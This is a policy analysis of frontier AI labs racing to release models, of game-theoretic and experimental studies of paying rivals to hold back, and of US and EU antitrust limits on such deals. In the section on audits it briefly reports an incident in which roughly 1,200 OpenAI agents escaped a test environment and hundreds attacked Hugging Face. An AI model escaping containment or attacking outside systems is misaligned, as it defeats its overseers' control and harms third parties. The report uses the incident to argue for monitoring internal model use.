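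Compensation becomes useful when one company is well ahead. Fudenberg and Koh do not study payments, but their formulas allow a rough calculation. If the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above the safe level and the leader is exactly at that level, it will wait for its rival to catch up only if it earns less than about 2.4 times as much as the rival. A leader that earns 3.3 times as much prefers to race, but if it waited, the follower would gain about 13 times what the leader lost. The follower could therefore pay the leader to wait, and could stop paying once the ratio of their earnings fell to 2.4, because the leader would then wait anyway. This leader is in C's position, although its loss comes from giving up a lead rather than from delaying one finished model.

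Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the companies give up less growth by staying safe. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the safe level, racing can remain a stable outcome even if safety research moves almost as fast as the companies can.

The only cost of a disaster in this model is the two companies' lost future profits. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, companies that also took society's losses into account would find it easier to slow down. The first row of the table therefore describes cases in which the companies would rather race, even if racing is not best for the public. To prevent a race in those cases, a state would have to add its own money or impose a legal limit.

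### Hidden progress and mistrust

Pacing depends on each company seeing what the other does. AI developers usually have more advanced models in their laboratories than on sale, so Fudenberg and Koh also study what happens when a company's progress stays hidden for a fixed time. A company that speeds up secretly can then build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

When the effective hazard is below the lower limit, pacing fails however short the delay in discovering cheating. Above the upper limit, it can survive any delay. If the hazard is between the two limits and capped below the upper one, pacing can survive delays only up to a maximum length. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, that maximum is long enough for a cheating company to reach about 2.5 times its rival's profit before discovery. At a hazard of 0.6, a secret profit lead of 14%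 makes cheating worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay, and give METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as an example.

A fixed payment gives no protection against such cheating, because it is the same whether or not the company cheats. A deposit could help if the company lost it when caught. But if the money went to a rival, the rival would gain by making false accusations, so an outsider would have to judge each case.

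Mistrust can keep developers from holding back even when all of them would prefer to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. He said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and analyses a harsher model, in which a company that stops can never start again and each fears that its rival may be the kind that never stops. In one version, each company would gladly stop at once if the other did. They still race until disaster strikes if mistrust is high enough, and if it is moderate, they may either do the same or stop immediately.

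In that model, better monitoring can at first make matters worse. If a company can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to go first, so both may wait. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough. Developers that open their laboratories to outside evaluators might therefore do better to agree on a common date for stopping than to each promise to stop after the other does.

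### What racing costs three developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three identical laboratories during a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out what all three stand to gain.

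The last column below is not among Gan's results but follows from the same formulas. It sets the expected value of a laboratory in the ordinary race at 1:

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value of each laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 1 |
| One slows down alone | 0.06%, and 35% at each rival | 69 months, and about 20 at each rival | 57% | 0.8, and 2.1 for each rival |
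| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% | 3.2 |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 3.3 |

The common rule is the single research share that maximises the laboratories' joint value. It more than triples each laboratory's expected gain, so none would need compensation to accept it.

Gan explains the difference in speed by asking how much safety a laboratory must gain before it accepts one more month of delay. Under the common rule, a month is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least the monthly discount rate, r, which is 0.25%. A racing laboratory demands a reduction of

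Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of laboratories, π is the prize's share of everything they could gain, and κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning. With N = 3, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, the requirement is about 8.3%. Gan calls the gap between 8.3% and 0.25% the *racing wedge*. About 0.5 percentage points of it arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and about 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

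These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the 18 months and the 75% risk. Gan then chose κ so that the laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. The 18 months is therefore an input and the 69 months is the finding. The large role of the contest partly reflects how Gan fitted the numbers.

Compensation is more likely to matter when developers think the danger is moderate than when they all think it is extreme. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%, but by the same formulas each laboratory gains only about a fifth. A laboratory with a finished model could easily lose more than that by waiting.

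Developers that gain from a common rule can still gain more by breaking it. If two developers follow the rule and the third secretly returns to its racing speed, the third's expected value rises by about 40%, while the expected value of the other two falls almost to what it was in the race. A penalty would have to outweigh this gain, and a developer that had just won the prize might be powerful enough to avoid paying it.

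Payments could also compensate a laboratory that slows down alone. Its two rivals then slow down only slightly, and risk falls by 27% of the amount it would under a common rule. The laboratory loses about a fifth of its expected value, while each rival's value roughly doubles. Together, the rivals gain about ten times what it loses, so they could easily compensate it, but each would prefer that the other pay. All three would also be better off under the common rule.

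Gan finds that laboratories could reach the common pace without payments or a rule on speed if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead of the others, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some findings private, and publishing would also inform foreign rivals.

Like Fudenberg and Koh's model, these calculations omit the public. The common rule still leaves a 6% chance of catastrophe because that level suits the laboratories. If the public bore most of the damage, it would presumably want less risk, while customers waiting for better models might want less delay.

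### Sharing the winnings

If the contest causes most of the racing, developers could reduce it by making winning less valuable. Suppose Gan's three laboratories signed a binding promise that the winner would pay each of the others a third of the prize. Each would then receive the same amount whoever arrived first, so the incentives would match those in the table row where speed does not affect who wins. The risk would fall from 75% to 12% without any rule on speed. The payment removes most of the reason to hurry rather than compensating losers for holding back, and it balances the budget.

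The laboratories would have to agree on what counts as the prize, and the winner would have a strong incentive to understate it. Pooling their profits would also raise questions of competition law.

A *windfall clause* sends the money elsewhere. A developer that signs one promises to give a large share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a clause to an older model of a race, in which each company trades safety against speed and the fastest wins. Let s be the chance that the winner avoids disaster, and Δ its lead in ability over the runner-up. The number e measures how bad it is for a company to see a rival win, on a scale where 1 is as bad as disaster. When everyone knows everyone's abilities, the winner's safety is

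s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

A close race between companies that hate to lose is therefore dangerous. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the winner avoids disaster only 40% of the time.

Under the clause, the winner gives away a share τ of its profits. The companies may not value those good causes as highly as their own profits, so a second number, w, measures how bad it is for them to see money go there, on the same scale as e. In the formula for safety, the clause replaces e with

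e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

If w is 0.4, a pledge of about 71% makes the winner completely safe. With a full prize worth 1, the winner then gets 0.71 for certain, up from an expected 0.40, and the loser's result rises from 0.20 to 0.57. Both gain even though most of the winnings leave the group.

Bova and colleagues find that companies usually have more reason to sign the clause as the race gets more dangerous. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, which prevents free-riding. Companies rarely want to abandon it after they learn who is ahead, although the leader may want to weaken it.

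The result depends on companies responding strongly to the size of the prize and placing some value on the causes. If they considered the donations as bad as a disaster, the clause would achieve nothing. The clause would also have to bind a company when it is most powerful, as would any promise to split the prize. And it would do little for C, which objects to losing sales now and may never receive a windfall.

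### How people behave in a race

The models assume that companies calculate correctly, but people in a race may react to one another in ways the models don't capture. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment with 338 people. Pairs of participants played rival companies and repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won a prize.

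A winner who had taken risks could lose everything earned in the task. The chance of losing it was 10%, 60% or 90% for a winner who had always chosen unsafe development, depending on the version of the game. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people more willing to take risks would choose unsafe development more often. The data supported neither prediction.

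In further analyses, which were not planned in advance, participants responded mainly to the race itself. When a participant was level with a rival and had just played safe, the odds that the participant would choose unsafe development were nearly twice as high after an unsafe choice by the rival. Participants who had fallen behind tended to take more risks, and those ahead tended to take fewer. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these patterns do not prove cause and effect.

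The players also risked only their own earnings, whereas an accident with a powerful model could harm every developer. They could not offer payments or sign agreements, so the experiment cannot show whether money would have slowed the race. It does suggest a weakness in payments that developers set long in advance. If falling behind makes a company more willing to take risks, it will also value a threshold less, and a payment that was enough when the agreement began may be too small a year later.

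### What developers have promised so far

The most detailed plan for a common threshold contains penalties but no compensation. Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that outside testers or the developers themselves check advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, and other developers pause work on similar models. All of them resume only after someone has investigated the danger and the models meet a safety standard, possibly stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

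The plan has four versions, in which developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, give a shared auditor the power to order a pause, or obey a law. Alaga and Schuett think that a law should eventually require pauses, and consider the shared auditor particularly promising in the meantime. They acknowledge that a pause could cost a company billions of dollars, and that a company that breaches a contract may pay the penalty and carry on. They therefore propose large penalties tied to revenue.

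Compensation paid at the end of a hold could reduce the penalty needed to keep a developer in the agreement, because the developer would recover its loss by staying and forfeit the payment by leaving. The joint hold discussed earlier costs C 50 million. If C could end up 20 million ahead of the default by releasing its model while A and B held back, only a penalty above 70 million would keep it in the agreement without compensation. If C were to receive 55 million when the hold ended, and nothing if it broke the hold, a penalty above 15 million would be enough.

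Alaga and Schuett foresee that a developer might dishonestly trigger a pause, either to slow its competitors if it is leading or to catch up if it is behind. Payments would also make this problem worse, because a developer in C's position could profit from making its own model fail the test. The payments would therefore require an independent tester, and perhaps a rule that excludes the developer whose model triggered the pause from compensation. But that rule would give developers a reason to hide bad results.

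Some companies' safety frameworks, which state how they will handle dangerous models, have allowed exceptions based on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since replaced, contained a similar exception.

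Such clauses resemble the threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both companies race forever once either deviates. But that threat works because each company knows in advance that it would lose by provoking the race. An exception that a company may choose to use after a rival releases a model protects that company from falling behind, but it gives the rival little reason to wait and nothing in return for keeping its own safeguards in place.

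The statements of 2026 expressed willingness to slow down but did not set a threshold. *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,386 signatories by mid-September according to Fudenberg and Koh, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but did not promise a slowdown. Amodei's September essay argued that slower progress would give safety research and institutions time to catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. If these leaders all prefer a joint slowdown, they are in the middle case of Fudenberg and Koh's table and mainly need proof of one another's conduct. Their public support does not show whether any of them would still agree to slow down if they had a finished model that their rivals lacked.

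The White House Accord is more specific about controls, but it also leaves each company free to choose its own speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. In Gan's calculations, raising the share of computing power that each laboratory spends on safety from 5% to 25% still lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, even though the laboratories use some of the added safety to race faster. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4%.

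The outside auditors the Accord calls for could make a later threshold easier to enforce if they reported hidden progress to the other companies. But, as Gan notes, the Accord does not require signatories to publish audit results. So a company that wanted to slow down only if its rivals did might still be unable to tell whether they had.

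## Have rivals paid each other to hold back, and could AI developers lawfully do so?

Rivals have paid each other to hold back, sometimes for decades. The most successful examples are agreements between governments, which competition law does not restrain. When companies have made similar payments, courts have often found that the companies were sharing the profits of reduced competition.

### Payments for seals, refrigerants and reactor accidents

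Around 1900, the United States and Russia owned the main islands where northern fur seals bred, while Canadian and Japanese crews hunted the same seals at sea. Hunting at sea was wasteful because the crews killed nursing mothers and lost many of the animals they shot. Under the North Pacific Fur Seal Convention of 1911, Canada (represented by Britain) and Japan stopped hunting seals at sea. In return, the United States gave each of them 15% of the skins it took on its Pribilof Islands, and Russia did the same with skins from its islands. Japan gave each of the other three countries 10% of the skins taken on its small breeding island.

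A 15% share alone would have let the United States reduce its payment by killing fewer seals. The treaty therefore guaranteed Canada and Japan each at least 1,000 American skins per year, or $10,000 if the United States stopped commercial killing altogether. From a catch of 5,000 skins, each would receive 1,000 instead of 750. The United States also advanced each country $200,000. The herd grew from perhaps 200,000 animals at most to well over a million by the 1940s. Japan left in 1941, arguing that the seals were damaging its fisheries, but a new treaty restored the 15% shares in 1957.

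These payments compensated countries for holding back. No country had to state what the hunt was worth to it, and officials could count the skins. Canada and Japan also had a reason to want the herd to recover, because a larger herd meant larger payments. AI developers that hold back models would have no comparable harvest to divide.

The Multilateral Fund combines compensation with cost-sharing. Governments created it in 1990 under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Richer countries contribute according to the scale for United Nations dues, and developing countries receive the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, such as the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory. China and India had refused to join the Protocol without such help. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if both countries joined,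 which they did. The budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million.

The Fund has also paid for lost production. In 1999 its committee agreed to give China $150 million to close its factories for CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals. The Fund does not pay to convert capacity installed after 25 July 1995, so nobody can build a factory now and collect money for converting it. Countries have since given up almost all use of the chemicals the Protocol originally covered, although cheap substitutes and restrictions on trade with non-members also helped.

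The operators of US nuclear reactors share the cost of accidents but do not pay one another for restraint. Under the Price–Anderson Act, each site carries $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator owes a *retrospective premium*, charged only after the accident, of up to about $158 million per reactor and no more than about $25 million in any year. With some 95 reactors, these premiums add about $15 billion of cover. An accident costing $2 billion would use up the ordinary insurance and then cost operators about $16 million per reactor, whether or not they had been careful. No accident has yet triggered these premiums. After Three Mile Island, the worst US reactor accident, insurers paid about $71 million from the ordinary insurance.

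| Arrangement | Who pays | How members set the amount | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seal treaty | owners of the breeding islands | fixed shares of the catch, with a minimum | compensation for restraint |
| Multilateral Fund | richer countries | assessed costs of complying, split by ability to pay | compensation, with cost-sharing among the payers |
| Price–Anderson | every reactor operator | equal amounts per reactor, up to a limit | cost-sharing after an accident |

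None of the three bases payments on valuations that members report. The fur seal treaty comes closest to a veto rule with fixed payments, since all four countries had to accept the shares before it took effect.

### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints. They judge some agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. Others, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, are *illegal per se*, which means that courts condemn them without hearing any justification.

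A joint hold looks like a limit on output, because developers agree not to sell a class of products for a time. Paying them to hold back strengthens the resemblance. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), a company had stopped selling bar-exam courses in Georgia in favour of a rival. The rival paid it $100 per student and 40% of revenue above $350 per student, and soon raised its own price from $150 to more than $400. The Supreme Court held that the agreement was unlawful on its face.

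The developers would argue that they were preventing accidents, a defence that a court might reject even under the rule of reason, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). In a 1978 case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, saying that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that only a failed test can trigger, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the developers.

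### Drug makers that paid rivals to wait

The closest US precedent for paying a rival to delay a product is *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay sold AndroGel, a testosterone gel, and held a patent on it. Generic drug makers claimed the patent was invalid or their products did not infringe it, and Solvay sued them. In the settlement, Actavis agreed to keep its generic version off the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years, and two other companies a total of $72 million. The companies said the money was for services, such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, argued that the services were worth little.

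A hypothetical example shows why both sides might want such a deal. Suppose the original maker earns 100 million a year alone. If a generic version appears, the original maker earns 40 million and the generic maker 20 million, while patients and insurers save the other 40 million. A year's delay therefore gains the original maker 60 million and loses its rival 20 million. Any payment between 20 and 60 million leaves both better off, and their joint gain of 40 million comes entirely from patients and insurers. The delay would still be efficient under the definition used for A, B and C, which counts only the participants' gains and losses.

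The Supreme Court told lower courts to judge such payments under the rule of reason, rather than ban them outright or allow them merely because Solvay had a patent. The courts were to consider how large the payment was, how it compared with the cost of continuing the lawsuit, whether it paid for real services, and whether the companies had any other convincing explanation. A large payment without a good explanation suggests that the companies are sharing monopoly profits.

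C's compensation would be hard to defend on these terms. It is large because it replaces the profits C would have earned by competing, which is what made the payments in *Actavis* suspicious. The developers also have no patent that might entitle one of them to exclude the others. Their best defense would be that A and B hold back too, and that their gains come from avoided accidents. But if half of A's 60 million came from customers who would otherwise have switched to C's model, A would partly be paying C not to compete. The theory of payments treats both kinds of gain alike, but a court presumably would not.

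### Why commitment raises the legal risk

Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing plan has four versions with different degrees of commitment. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses the antitrust risk of each. The last column is an inference about adding payments, which the plan does not include.

| Version | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead | What payments would change |
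|---|---|---|
| Each developer pauses by its own choice | little, because there is no agreement | a promise to pay for a pause would itself be an agreement |
| Each signs separately with a shared auditor | uncertain, since one company's failed test stops another's sales | money passing between developers would link the separate contracts |
| Developers sign a contract with one another | considerable, and possibly illegal per se | payments would add to the evidence of a limit on output |
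| A law requires the pause | none for obeying the law | the law could set the compensation |

Courts sometimes decline to condemn an agreement per se when they have little experience with its type, or when competitors must cooperate for a product to exist at all. An independent auditor and an objective test might help developers avoid per se condemnation. Felstead's 2026 article adds that the features that make a pause effective, including commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties, also help to prove an illegal agreement. A signed schedule of payments would also help to prove one.

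A lawsuit already tests how little commitment counts as an illegal agreement. Huamani reports that the subscribers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to collective restraint. They base much of their case on public statements. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they count the other leaders' same-day endorsements of Amodei's essay as confirmation of a deal. Companies do not break section 1 just by behaving alike, so the plaintiffs will have to show that the executives did more than agree with an idea.

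*SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November a California federal judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from a proposed class action by AI users. This appears to be the same case. The ruling concerns which companies must defend the claims together and does not establish that they made a deal.

### The European exception

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit production or technical development. But Article 101(3) exempts agreements that improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only indispensable restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place.

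In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing-machine makers, who together supplied more than 90% of the European market, to stop producing and importing the least energy-efficient machines. The Commission counted the environmental benefit to society as well as buyers' lower electricity bills. An agreement to withhold dangerous AI models could resemble this one, but the washing-machine makers did not pay one another, and their energy savings were far easier to estimate than the danger of a new AI model.

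The European Court of Justice was much less receptive to a plan that did include payments. Irish beef processors wanted to cut their industry's capacity by 25%. Some would close their plants and stay out of the business in Ireland for two years. The rest would compensate them through a levy of 2 euros on each animal they slaughtered within their usual share and 11 euros on each one above it. The Court ruled in 2008 that the plan's object was to restrict competition. It left the Irish courts to decide whether the plan qualified for an exemption, and the processors later dropped their claim to one.

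The developers would therefore have to defend the compensation itself. They could argue that it is indispensable because C would not join without it. But only C knows its true loss, so they would struggle to prove that 55 million was no more than necessary. The hold would also have to end when the models passed the test, and the developers would have to keep competing on price and on other models.

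Rivals can also break the same rules by agreeing to limit their caution. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers that agreed on a minimum safety standard could face a similar charge if they also agreed not to exceed it.

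### Guidance, exemptions and bills in 2026

US companies have little official guidance on how far they may cooperate with competitors. In December 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies, the FTC and the Department of Justice, withdrew their guidelines on such collaboration. They began an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, but had issued no replacement by July, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

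Existing antitrust exemptions cover only parts of an agreement to delay a release. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, examines the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead proposes amending it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, for a limited time and subject to review. An exemption modeled on the 2015 law for sharing information about cyber threats would help developers exchange test results, but would not let them delay a release together.

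The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence, as manufacturers did for pandemic supplies in 2020. The Attorney General must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. Nobody has tested whether this defence could cover a hold on AI models or payments between developers.

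In his September essay, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Stanley Woodward, who headed antitrust enforcement at the Department of Justice, was more open. He said the government was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information to cover AI, and he offered to meet any leading developer, but none had asked for a meeting (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption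 that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Developers can also ask the Department of Justice for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. A, B and C have no more direct way to learn how officials view their payments. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that agency guidance governs only the agency's own enforcement. Courts may find it persuasive, but state prosecutors and private plaintiffs can still sue.

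A law requiring developers to hold back would remove most of the problem. Tam's *United States* reports that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, tests before release, or ways to suspend dangerous systems, but that none had become law by late November. State laws have gone further on transparency and audits. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

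### Is the fear of antitrust overstated?

Many lawyers think developers can already do more together than the debate implies. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow joint safety work. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

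The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a group of unnamed antitrust experts on this question. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another objected to letting officials trade off competition against safety at all, arguing that such tradeoffs are outside their expertise and that people could then seek the same treatment for other social goals.

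Most of these reassurances concern sharing information and testing models together. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further. According to Clubic, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the *ancillary restraints* doctrine protects them. This doctrine allows restrictions that are reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their case by presenting the slowdown as the goal. In his view, they could have developed safety protocols together and treated delayed releases as a consequence.

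Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly says that a court is likely to view a promise to slow down together very differently from a joint investment in safety research by companies that still set their own schedules. But the purpose of the deal between A, B and C is to set a common schedule, and C receives money for accepting it, no matter how the agreement is worded.

Critics fear that large companies would use safety to keep rivals out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, said that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar worries among lawmakers. aicentral describes a plausible way this could happen,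 in which a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when its competitors' models reach the market.

A, B and C could hold back a newcomer by choosing a test that their own next models would soon pass and the newcomer's would not. They could do this without payments, but payments would also let them compensate any member that the test delayed, while the newcomer got nothing. An independent body should therefore set the test, and any developer that meets it should be free to release.

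Developers have good reason to think they may lawfully share warnings and test one another's models. The fear of antitrust seems justified for a paid joint hold in the United States, because such a hold combines a limit on output with compensation for lost sales. A and C could reduce the risk by jointly asking Congress for a law that imposes the hold and sets the payments, since the Supreme Court has long protected joint lobbying. They could not safely begin the hold before the law passed.

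### Deposits, inspections and default

If the hold were illegal, the developers would also have trouble enforcing it. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), a man who had bought onions refused to pay, arguing that the sale was part of an illegal deal to keep onions off the market. The Supreme Court made him pay because he had received the onions at a fair price, but added that courts must not help carry out the illegal restraint itself. C delivers only restraint, so if A refused to pay after C had held back, courts might not help C collect.

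Even if the hold were lawful, C would face the risk that a payer runs out of money. If C holds back and loses 50 million, and A then fails to pay its 40 million, C receives only B's 15 million and ends up 35 million behind. Making B cover the shortfall would shift that 35 million loss to B, which would pay 55 million for a hold it values at 20 million. B agreed to pay only 15 million, so making it guarantee A's debt would violate voluntary participation.

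The simplest protection is *escrow*, in which a neutral third party holds the money. A deposits 40 million and B deposits 15 million before anyone votes. If any developer refuses the hold, A and B get their deposits back. If everyone accepts, C receives the 55 million when the hold ends. The deposits do not affect the incentive to be honest, because the amounts are still fixed in advance. But at an interest rate of 5%, tying up the money for a year costs A 2 million and B 0.75 million, unless the account earns the same rate. Nuclear regulation provides a precedent, since US reactor operators must show that they could pay their retrospective premiums, and escrow deposits are one accepted way to do so.

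C needs a deposit too. If it forfeits the whole 55 million for breaking the hold, the deposit must be slightly more than 15 million, based on the earlier calculation. A and B should also make deposits against their own breaches. Any forfeited deposit should go to someone outside the group, to avoid rewarding false accusations.

Large penalties make mistakes expensive. Suppose that the escrow agent wrongly finds C in breach with probability p. C then loses 50 from the hold and 15 from its deposit and receives nothing, instead of ending up 5 ahead. Its expected result is

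5(1 − p) − 65p = 5 − 70p,

so an honest C would refuse the hold if it expected an error rate above about 7%. The developers could pay C more, or pay it in monthly instalments, so that a mistake late in the hold would cost it less. But instalments also weaken the incentive to stay. Once C has received half the money, it has only the other half to lose.

An auditor must check internal use as well as public releases. A developer could keep a model off the market and still use it to write code, run experiments or train a successor. It would then lose less from the hold than it claimed, and could end the hold further ahead of its rivals. Internal use can also cause the kind of accident that the hold is meant to prevent. Holland & Knight describe a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hundreds attacked the company Hugging Face. About 95% of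 the agents were running an internal research model.

The auditor would therefore need to know which models each developer has, what they can do, who uses them inside the company and for what, and whether the developer is training new models with their help. It would also need to look for disguised releases, such as a licence to a business partner. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could do much of this, because they would have access similar to an employee's to a company's internal systems and training processes. Anthropic has committed to hosting them without waiting for its rivals.

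An auditor with this much access could create an antitrust problem if it passed one developer's plans to another. In July 2026 a US appeals court revived a lawsuit that accuses Atlantic City casino-hotels of fixing room rates through shared pricing software. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the judges relied partly on claims that the hotels had supplied private data to the same system. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels in 2025. A shared auditor would be safer if it told the other developers only whether each company had complied, and sent everything else to a public authority.

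### Making rivals share the damage

The law could also give developers a reason to restrain one another without requiring payment for restraint. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a company causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other leading AI companies be required to cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, estimated by a formula from inputs such as computing power, model size and revenue. The proposal is modeled on the state funds through which US insurers cover the obligations of an insolvent competitor.

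Like Price–Anderson, Friedman's plan shares costs after an accident. Under his plan a safer company would owe less, whereas a nuclear operator owes the same limited amount for each reactor however safely it runs it. Both arrangements give companies a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, US nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, partly because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against them all.

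Shared liability could have a large effect on a joint hold. In the earlier example, a release with a 1% chance of causing 20 billion in damage was still worth 30 million to C on average, because C could pay only 2 billion. Under shared liability, A and B would have to cover the other 18 billion, at an expected cost of 180 million. C would still prefer to release, but it would now be worthwhile for A and B to pay it far more than 30 million to stop.

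Shared liability would thus bring the group's valuations closer to the true cost of an accident, and it would apply to every leading developer, including those that refused to join a hold. It would also strengthen C's bargaining position, so C would gain more by threatening to release a dangerous model. Friedman expects companies to respond by monitoring one another and making safety agreements. He thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive the rule of reason, but suggests that the law creating the liability include an antitrust exemption to remove any doubt.

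Companies might take more risks if they knew that others would share the bill. Friedman's main safeguard is that the others pay nothing until the responsible company has exhausted its own funds. He acknowledges that bankrupting a company could be a mistake if it was close to an important advance in safety, and considers having the others contribute earlier, through loans that the company must repay.

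The other developers might also be unable to pay. If A and B had only 5 billion between them, 13 billion of the damage would remain uncovered, and neither company would have a financial reason to prevent that part. Price–Anderson deals with a smaller version of this problem by limiting each operator's share and letting the Nuclear Regulatory Commission guarantee late premiums and recover the money afterwards. A similar public guarantee for AI would protect victims better, but it would bring back the outside funder that the developers' payments were meant to replace.
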